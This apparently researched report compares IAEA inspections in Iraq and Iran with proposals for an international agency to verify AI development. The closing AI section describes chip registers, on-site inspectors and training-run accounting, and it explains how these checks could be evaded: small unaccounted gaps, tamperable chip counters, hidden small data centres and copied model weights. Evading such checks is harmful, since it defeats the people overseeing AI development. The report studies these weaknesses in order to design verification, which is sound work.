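The next dispute was over access to Saddam's presidential sites. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, an American it accused of spying, and in February it refused unrestricted access to the palaces (Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998)). UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and negotiated special procedures, under which diplomats accompanied inspectors to eight sites. The agreement lasted less than six months. Iraq suspended cooperation with UNSCOM on 5 August and stopped all UNSCOM inspections on 31 October, according to ABC17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*.

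The oil embargo had become a weaker incentive for Iraq to cooperate. Under resolution 687 it would end once Iraq had disarmed, but the US Secretary of State said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree with lifting sanctions for disarmament alone. Iraqi leaders could therefore doubt that cooperation would ever get the embargo lifted.

Iraq gave way in November under the threat of air strikes, but only for a month. On 16 December Butler withdrew UNSCOM's staff, and the IAEA's inspectors left too. American and British aircraft began bombing that night. Kelley writes that Iraq threw the inspectors out, but the IAEA's January 2003 report to the Security Council, published by the Acronym Institute, says that they withdrew. Iraq was responsible for their absence afterwards, because it refused to let them return.

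The departure ended the factory visits, the tool checks and the environmental sampling, but Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. Inspectors went to Tuwaitha in January 2000, 2001 and 2002 to check uranium under seal, and the IAEA said Iraq provided the necessary cooperation. The visits confirmed that the declared uranium was still there but could not establish whether Iraq was building centrifuges elsewhere.

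### The cost of four years

Iraq could have made significant nuclear progress in the four years without inspectors, from 1998 to 2002. Baute notes that it had advanced far between 1987 and 1990, but adds that after 1998 it had far fewer assets and was under sanctions.

The IAEA could only monitor Iraq from outside the country. It bought commercial satellite images once good ones became available at the end of 1999, and from May 2002 it reviewed contracts for exports to Iraq. Neither the images nor the contracts could show what was happening inside a factory. Kelley says that member states supplied almost no information during this period.

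Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002. They had kept their databases, and within three months they resolved most of the concerns that governments had raised. Newsweek, in a passage reprinted with Baute's article, counted 247 inspections at 147 sites. Even so, ElBaradei, then the Director General, said in March 2003 that he needed more time to establish what Iraq had done while inspectors were absent.

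A comparison with 1997 gives a rough idea of how much the long absence set back monitoring. That year, the IAEA restored its monitoring in about two weeks after 23 days away. When the war began, it had still not finished recovering from an absence of almost four years, although it had rebuilt enough knowledge to contradict the main American claims.

### The estimate of October 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country and published its main findings in 2004.

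| | US estimate, October 2002 | IAEA, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted around the time inspectors left in 1998 | No evidence of a revival | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
| Aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy | For centrifuges, most agencies thought | Probably for rockets | Best explained by rockets |
| Uranium from abroad | Iraq was trying to buy it | Documents about a purchase from Niger were forgeries | No evidence of attempts after 1991 |
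| Prospect of a bomb | Probably 2007 to 2009, or within a year if Iraq got foreign HEU | No programme found | Iraq's ability to rebuild the programme had decayed |

The estimate thus dated the revival to when inspectors could no longer check for it. The Survey Group did conclude that Saddam hoped to restore Iraq's weapons capability once sanctions ended. It also reported that the head of the centrifuge programme had buried documents and parts in his garden in 1991, where inspectors never found them. The IAEA had warned in 1998 that Iraq might have kept such items. The buried documents and parts would have saved time in a new programme but did not themselves constitute one.

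### Why the estimate was wrong

The gap in inspections explains much of the error. Analysts had lost their best source and had to interpret purchases, satellite images and the stories of defectors, some of whom lied. Inspectors could have visited the rocket factory and examined and measured the tubes, as they did in the winter of 2002. Baute asks how many such concerns they could easily have settled had they been in Iraq all along.

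But others with access to much the same evidence disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq had restarted its programme, and centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to enrichment, so the lack of inspections alone cannot explain the majority's confidence.

US agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to do so again, which contributed to the suspicions of 2002. Iraq had also lied to inspectors for years, so few people believed its denials even when they were true. Staff in Washington had changed jobs, and Kelley says that much of the information governments gave inspectors in 2002 repeated suspicions the inspectors had dealt with about ten years earlier. Baute also blames the IAEA, because it had described its success in technical reports that few people read while the news covered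 UNSCOM's confrontations.

The IAEA's cautious wording may have made its reports easier to dismiss. The agency said that it had found "no indication" of banned activity but acknowledged that this did not prove there was none. A reader who already believed in a hidden programme could therefore accept the reports and still believe in it.

If the gap in inspections had been the main cause of the error, the US government should have revised its position once inspectors returned and reported new findings. By March 2003 inspectors had challenged its evidence on both the tubes and the uranium, but it did not change its public position. The gap therefore explains how the error could arise better than why it persisted.

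### Why the findings did not stop the war

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Nine days later US Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of missing what Saddam was doing. His description of the IAEA's record was fair for the 1980s but ignored what inspectors had achieved since 1991.

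The case for war also included the US accusation that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, still had unanswered questions about both, which the IAEA could not settle. In November 2002 the Security Council had given Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and required a full declaration. The United States argued that Iraq had to prove its compliance and that a lack of evidence against it was not enough.

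ElBaradei's request for more time had little chance of success. More than 200,000 American and British troops were already in the region, and keeping them there for months would have been costly. The US government also wanted to remove Saddam, which inspections could not do. Most Council members wanted inspections to continue, but they could not compel the United States to wait. On 17 March, the United States and Britain abandoned their attempt to win a further resolution. Inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

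## When inspection findings precede an attack, and the effect on cooperation

In 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded anyway. On two other occasions, bombing began a day after an unfavourable finding. In December 1998, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully, which set off American and British air strikes that the United States had already threatened. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. This helped Israel justify an attack it had been planning for months, but probably did not cause it. One reason Iran now gives for keeping inspectors out is that inspections could help its attackers.

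### Iraq, 1998

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October | Iraq stops all UNSCOM inspections |
| 14 November | Iraq promises full cooperation, and President Clinton calls off missile attacks he had ordered |
| 17 November | Inspectors return |
| 24 November | Butler tells the Security Council that he expects to report in two or three weeks |
| 15 December | Butler delivers his report |
| 16 December | UNSCOM and IAEA staff leave, and the bombing begins |

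The US military was ready to attack a month before Butler reported. Clinton had already ordered the November attacks when Iraq gave way, according to Inter Press Service (1998), and he warned that he would act without further notice if Iraq broke its promise. The Council also knew when to expect the report, because Butler had given it his timetable in November, as he recalled in a letter published by the United Nations (1998). He kept to that timetable.

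Leopold reports in *Butler Report On Iraq Said To Be Negative* that Butler concluded Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised", and that this had prevented any progress on disarmament. UNSCOM had asked for twelve sets of documents and received one. Butler acknowledged that most visits to monitored sites had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation. But the Council wanted "unconditional and sustained cooperation", a standard that UNSCOM quoted at the start of the report, so a few refusals were enough for Iraq to fall short of it.

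The IAEA was more positive, writing that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to do its work. Annan (1998) sent the IAEA's letter and Butler's report to the Council with his own *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*. He gave the Council three options, none involving force: put off a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review. The Council was discussing the reports when the bombing started.

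Washington may have known Butler's conclusions before the Council did. Dixon, writing in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left Weekly, quotes a New York Times report that Butler had briefed American officials by 11 December, and a Washington Post report that officials played "a direct role in shaping" the text. Butler denied that Washington had dictated his findings. An early briefing would have helped the US military prepare, but it would not mean that Butler had changed his conclusions. Iraq had withheld most of the documents.

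Clinton cited Butler's report when he announced the attack. He said he had to act before Ramadan, which would begin that weekend, and before Iraq could disperse its forces. Critics suspected another motive, because the House of Representatives was about to vote on his impeachment. Security Council Report's *S/1998/1172* says Butler's report "prompted" the bombing, which is fair because Clinton had made Iraq's cooperation the condition for holding back. He would have had trouble justifying an attack that week if Butler had reported that Iraq was cooperating.

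### American spying through UNSCOM

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the commission to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's government, and American officials confirmed part of the story.

From 1996, UNSCOM intercepted the communications of Iraqi security units to find out how they were hiding weapons. These units also protected Saddam, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to find or overthrow him. According to Scott Ritter, the former inspector whom Iraq had accused of spying, the United States took over the operation in 1998 and gave UNSCOM little of what it collected.

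In March 1999 the Post's Barton Gellman reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not approved. American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the radio relay system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras at Iraqi factories. The equipment let the United States listen to Iraqi military communications for nearly three years.

Some of this intelligence probably helped the United States choose targets in December 1998. William Arkin, a military analyst who studied the target list, counted 49 of its 100 targets as part of Saddam's ruling and security apparatus. Only 13 had links to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. He attributed part of the planners' knowledge of that apparatus to UNSCOM.

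The disclosures about spying gave Iraq a real grievance on top of its other reasons for keeping inspectors out. UNSCOM had relied heavily on staff lent and paid by governments. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its own inspectors, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give inspectors intelligence but receive none in return. This approach made spying harder, but UNMOVIC still had to report its findings to the Security Council, of which the United States was a member.

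### Iran, 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | The Board asks Grossi for a full assessment of Iran by spring 2025 |
| 31 May 2025 | Grossi sends his assessment to the Board |
| 3 June | Iran sends the IAEA a written reply |
| 12 June | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance |
| 13 June | Israel attacks |

Grossi's assessment was mainly about the past. He concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at a fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018, and the IAEA didn't know where the material or equipment had gone. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the assessment also said the agency had "no credible indications" of an ongoing programme of this kind.

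According to The Express Tribune's *Report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, a separate quarterly report put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 408.6 kg on 17 May, 133.8 kg more than in the previous report in February.

On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The resolution, published by the IAEA, gave the correct dates for the old programme but did not repeat the agency's statement that it had no credible indications of a current one. The Board postponed deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council and supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. The resolution did not recommend or authorise an attack.

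DW reported that Iran responded that day by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow. According to UN News, rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating.

The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified the attack by saying that Iran "could produce a nuclear weapon in a very short time", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. He said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. This matches the IAEA's stock figure of 408.6 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 245 kg of U-235, or 9.8 significant quantities. He also said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons, but that claim relied on Israeli intelligence, and the IAEA's assessment did not support it.

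Israel had decided to attack well before the Board voted. Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and first planned to strike at the end of April 2025. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran for the operation, and must have started before the vote. President Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear deal, and he noted on 13 June that it was day 61.

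*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. The vote may have affected which day Israel attacked, but it came too late to explain the decision to attack.

An attack can also come soon after an inspection finding by chance. The IAEA's report on the uranium in the Isfahan tunnels came out on 27 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked the next day. If they had used the report to choose targets, the tunnels would have been an obvious one, but the IAEA's list of damage from that spring doesn't include Isfahan.

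### Grossi on an Iranian weapons effort

After the bombing began, Grossi repeatedly explained in interviews what the IAEA had and had not found. On 17 June 2025 he told CNN that the agency had no "proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" (*IAEA Chief Says There's 'No Proof' Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*). On 20 June he told Fox News that Iran had enough material for several warheads but that this "should not be equated with a nuclear weapon" (Owen and Tobin, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says Iran has material to build bombs*).

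On 18 June, Grossi told Sky News that the IAEA "could not affirm" any systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon at that moment, but he was careful not to say that Iran had no weapons programme. The headline of Ukrainian News' *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons* presented this lack of evidence as a denial. He kept to his position in October, saying that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran wanted a bomb, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025).

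Iranian officials thought Grossi had spoken too late. Rudaw reported that Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Grossi's "procrastination paved the way" for Israel. The accusation is partly unfair, because Grossi had already told the Board much the same thing in his assessment of 31 May. But the assessment was confidential when he issued it, and few people outside the Board would have known which sentence mattered most. He could have given it more publicity before the vote.

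### How well documented Iran's charges of leaks are

Confidential IAEA reports have leaked to the press. In late 2020 Reuters reported, citing one of them, that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges underground at Natanz. Iran threatened legal action over the leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* quotes at length from the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026.

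These leaks don't necessarily come from inspectors, since the IAEA sends such reports to its member states. Al-Manar's *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Lebanese network Al-Mayadeen published eight letters between Iran and Grossi that the agency had just circulated. Both outlets are sympathetic to Iran, so the leaks evidently don't come only from Iran's opponents.

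In June 2025 Iranian state media made a much more serious charge, claiming that documents taken from Israel proved the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. Nobody outside Iran has publicly verified this. Some names were already public, because a 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. An attack widely attributed to Israel killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi-Davani on 13 June 2025.

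There is better evidence that intelligence passed from Israel to the IAEA. Netanyahu publicly named Turquzabad in September 2018, and inspectors who went there in 2019 found traces of uranium. The IAEA relied on its own samples for that finding, but information from Israel started part of the investigation that led to the non-compliance finding. Iran can reasonably object to Israel's role, but it still has to explain the uranium.

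Nothing published about the IAEA in Iran resembles the hidden receivers in Iraq. Israel and the United States also didn't need a secret source to find Natanz, Fordow or the Isfahan plants, which had been publicly known for years.

### Access to the bombed sites as damage assessment

Iran's fear about future inspections is more convincing than its claims about past leaks. Eslami said the United States and Israel wanted inspectors to visit the bombed plants only because "they want to see what happened to these sites", according to Nuclear Engineering International. An air force that has bombed an underground hall needs to know whether the machines inside still work, which an inspector could find out but satellites cannot show.

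Inspection findings could help an attacker choose targets even if no inspector spied. According to a later IAEA account, the Board asked Grossi in November 2025 to report on Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium, including the uranium's "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". The United States sits on the Board. If inspectors found intact cylinders in a particular tunnel and Grossi reported it as requested, the United States would learn that its bombs had failed to destroy them and roughly where to aim another strike.

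The American reward offer made the problem worse. On 6 November 2026 the US military offered up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for information about the nuclear programme's "facilities, equipment, and associated personnel", according to The Straits Times' *Iran slams US’ ‘repugnant’ $25 million reward for nuclear info*. Araghchi asked the UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and Grossi to condemn the offer. It is not aimed at inspectors in particular, but they and the Iranian staff who work with them have the kind of information it covers.

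According to Al-Manar's summary of the letters, Iran warned on 6 November that disclosing safeguards information, or even discussing it in public, could do irreparable harm to its security. On 10 November it asked Grossi to reaffirm that the IAEA was confidential, impartial and independent, to prevent any misuse of the information, and to take the matter to the Board. It also called for guarantees of safety for nuclear scientists and staff.

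Grossi replied on 12 November that the IAEA would strictly protect confidential information and would keep sending the Board factual reports. According to Al-Manar, he did not condemn the reward. He also could not guarantee the scientists' safety, because the IAEA has no control over what the United States or Israel does. He can keep both promises only if the reports leave out the details Iran most fears being disclosed.

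When Iran refused technical talks, Grossi argued that the talks could go ahead while others dealt with the causes of the crisis, as the Cairo talks had shown. He repeated his proposal for "gradual, technical steps" on 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The Western powers have insisted that Iran must admit inspectors in any case, and they have not publicly offered to limit what the Board learns from an inspection.

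### The referral to the Security Council

| Date | Board's decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance finding | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for a report on uranium and damaged plants | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Renewed demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

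The Board had last reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. It did so again in September 2026, with Russia, China and Niger voting against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The referral increased diplomatic pressure but is unlikely to produce more sanctions, because Russia and China can veto any new measures.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed plants. The IAEA's own report dates the finding to 12 June 2025, and the Board's 2026 resolution only recalls it. The mistaken date would make the finding look like a consequence of the attacks.

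Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told the Board on the day of the referral that the loss of continuity of knowledge was "a direct consequence of the unlawful war" and that the Board could not blame Iran for it. That objection does not apply to the 2025 finding, because the Board made it before the bombing began and based it on Iran's conduct since 2019.

His objection is stronger against the resolution of June 2026. According to the IAEA, the Board said in that resolution that Iran had failed to fix its non-compliance, "including" by not providing access to material that inspectors had been unable to verify for a year. The Board thus added a problem that began with the attacks to a much older complaint. Iran is responsible for its refusals since the attacks, at least at undamaged sites, but the Board did not mention the attacks or separate their effects from Iran's choices.

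Farrey defended the referral as a step that the IAEA's Statute had required since the 2025 finding, and said the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran a chance to cooperate. The explanation is procedurally sound, but it is less persuasive to Iran because the United States, which co-sponsored the resolution, bombed the plants during that wait.

Najafi also argued that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. But a state can also breach its safeguards agreement by failing to declare material or by obstructing inspectors. Alvira notes that governments have never agreed on a precise definition of non-compliance, which makes it easy for one side to treat a finding as proof of a bomb and for the other to dismiss it as politically motivated.

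### Findings, attacks and cooperation

Iran had cut back its cooperation after critical resolutions long before its plants were bombed. In June 2022, for example, it removed the monitoring cameras. But neither the November 2025 resolution nor the referral, for which Iran had threatened to retaliate, ended inspectors' visits.

The attacks did far more damage to inspections, because they immediately stopped all visits and led Iran to close the bombed plants. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. This suggests that Iran is also withholding access to gain something in negotiations, though its fear of being bombed could still be genuine.

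### Whether inspectors can report honestly without helping an attacker

Inspectors cannot prevent governments from using an honest report as grounds for war. Truthfully, Butler could not have certified full cooperation in 1998, and Grossi could not have called Iran's explanations credible in 2025. If either had softened his findings to avoid an attack, governments would have had less reason to believe later favourable reports.

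Governments can make less depend on a single report. In 1998 the United States made bombing conditional on one man's verdict, which gave both Washington and Baghdad a strong motive to pressure him. In 2025 the Board could have stated in its resolution that the IAEA had no credible indications of a current structured programme. Israel would probably still have attacked, but the finding would have been harder to present as evidence of a bomb.

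Inspectors have more control over whether their reports help an attacker choose targets. They can tell the Board how much uranium they have verified without identifying the building or tunnel that holds it. They can also refuse to carry equipment for intelligence services, and agencies can employ inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

These precautions would not fully protect Iran. Even a bare total would reveal how much of the uranium had survived, which the United States would want to know before deciding whether to bomb again. The IAEA cannot withhold the total, because the inspection's purpose is to find out how much uranium remains. Only a credible promise not to attack the material would remove the danger, and in early December 2026 Iran had no such promise from the United States or Israel.

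## Proposals for an IAEA-style agency for AI and what it would inspect

No worldwide agency has a right to inspect AI developers or the data centres they use. OpenAI proposed one in 2023, and researchers have since described in some detail what it would inspect. Its inspectors could count the specialised chips needed to develop AI, much as IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies. They would find it much harder to determine what the chips had computed, and could not track every copy of a finished model.

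### From OpenAI's post to a draft treaty

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman and two other company leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deployed their models. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose it. The proposal does not explain how the agency would get into a country that refused it entry.

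Altman also cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate that month, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the IAEA as a guide.

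In October 2026, Altman described three possible futures to his staff: an IAEA-style body, a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre CERN, and a single company powerful enough to cut off its rivals' computing. He seemed to favour the first, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which relayed a report by The Information. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that month that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

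The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on training, the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit its data. They measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations:

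| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |

The treaty's upper limit is strict enough to ban training runs of a size that companies have already carried out. For example, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

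Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stayed just under the limit could therefore train small models without oversight, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

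The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. On credible evidence of a violation, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have 24 hours to open the site. But the council would decide by consensus, so either power could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that board has a veto, so in this respect the council would be closer to the UN Security Council.

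The draft partly compensates for the veto by relying on both countries' intelligence services. The treaty's technical body would give the two governments everything it learned. If a country kept breaking the rules, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its AI work by other means, presumably including force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

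Other researchers have focused on how to verify an agreement, whatever limits it sets. Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School published a long report on this, *Verification for international AI governance*, in July 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals, including the draft treaty. Seven of the eight, including Oxford's, include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. The designers evidently agree on the basic method but disagree about what to prohibit.

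### What inspectors could check

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. No international register exists, and one would include only the chips that countries declare. Outsiders can trace some chips independently. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total.

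New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement. Export controls offer a way to practise checking chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video tours of data centres directed by an auditor, which it rates as relatively established. It also lists a novel method in which owners must return randomly chosen chips at short notice.

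Inspectors visiting data centres would check whether the declared chips were present and switched on, which needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. But occasional visits would not be enough, because 100,000 H100s running at half speed could in principle complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. A one-month detection goal, like the IAEA's for diverted HEU, would be far too slow, so the draft treaty stations inspectors in data centres permanently.

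Accurate records of training runs would show which code and data a developer used and how many operations each run took. Current rules rely largely on trust. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures companies report. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results. They could also review the training data, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that methods for proving which data produced a given model need more research.

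Inspectors could also draw up something like a material balance by comparing the operations a data centre could have performed with the jobs it declared. As at a large plutonium plant, a small percentage gap in the accounts could hide a violation. In a month, 100,000 H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so a prohibited run would make up less than 1% of the total. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the work might still miss it.

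Monitoring devices could narrow that gap. The H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Devices outside the chip, such as power meters and taps on the cables between chips, might be quicker because technicians could attach some of them to existing equipment. Software that analyses the kind of signals these devices record has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

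In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that cheaters could get around both kinds of device until much more research is done. They want experts to try to defeat the devices before governments rely on them. The earlier survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends the same.

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests new models before release, by agreement with their developers. A test can show whether a model will, for example, help someone build a weapon. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the company was deploying the same model they had tested. Even then, as Baker and colleagues point out, proof that a model meets a technical rule does not show that the rule prevents the harm it targets.

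Interviews with staff need little preparation and could expose a secret project that no device would detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to question a good share. The success of interviews would depend on how many people know about a violation and how well they lie. The draft treaty lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview, which might discourage frank answers. The draft also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers, which would help those willing to approach inspectors in private.

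### Uranium, chips and weights

A finished model's capabilities depend on its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are the product of AI development, as enriched uranium is the product of an enrichment plant, and the chips are closer to the centrifuges. IAEA inspectors can check both the centrifuges and the uranium, but an AI agency would have to rely mainly on checking the chips.

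| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Weights and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Scarce and slow to produce | A few companies can make the best ones | Anyone with a copy can make another |
| How to count it | Weigh it and test a sample | Check serial numbers | No reliable way |
| Evidence of past use | Often measurable years later | Very little once the logs are gone | A model does not reveal how many copies exist |
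| Amount that matters | 25 kg of U-235 in HEU | Unknown, and falling | One copy |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find no shortfall. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft treaty's upper limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think anyone could stop people from using those models, so the draft only forbids retraining them on a large scale.

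A finished training run is also difficult to reconstruct. Plutonium samples exposed North Korea's undeclared reprocessing, but a chip used to train a prohibited model looks just like one used to answer customers' questions.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could train it in a week. The draft treaty therefore bans research into more efficient training. This is probably its most intrusive rule and the hardest to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

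Falling requirements would also make secret sites harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before any other part of an agreement.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Non-proliferation specialists were among the first to object. Stewart (2023) responded to OpenAI within weeks in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. According to a summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he argued that AI is intangible, that private companies dominate it, and that there is no established way it could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also considered AI and nuclear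 technology too different for the model to work.

Supporters have a good answer to the objection that private companies develop AI. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, and governments have passed laws to make their chemical industries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters also argue that although AI models are intangible, inspectors can control chips instead. This argument is only half convincing. Controlling chips works for large training runs as long as these need thousands of chips, but it doesn't control models that people have already copied.

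Stewart's point about the missing path to catastrophe is the hardest to answer. The IAEA can define how much uranium matters because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the model becomes dangerous, and Scher and colleagues admit that their thresholds are guesses, set low as a precaution. An agency could enforce such a limit, but governments would have more trouble agreeing on it than on a uranium limit, and companies would have a stronger case for raising it.

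A more practical criticism, published in AI Frontiers, is that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from rules for particular uses of AI. This is a fair warning against waiting for a treaty, although OpenAI's original proposal left ordinary systems to national governments. It would be unfair to expect an AI agency to detect every violation when the IAEA doesn't. Ansari argues that because nobody can make monitoring equipment tamper-proof, it should reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do.

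### Oversight in late 2026

The outside checks that existed or were planned in late 2026 depended on the AI companies' consent. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

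The US government tests new models before release only if the developers agree, Inc. Russia reported in October, citing The Information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up a joint standards body but had not agreed on key questions. The heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed such rules, saying the rules would mainly protect the market leaders from competition.

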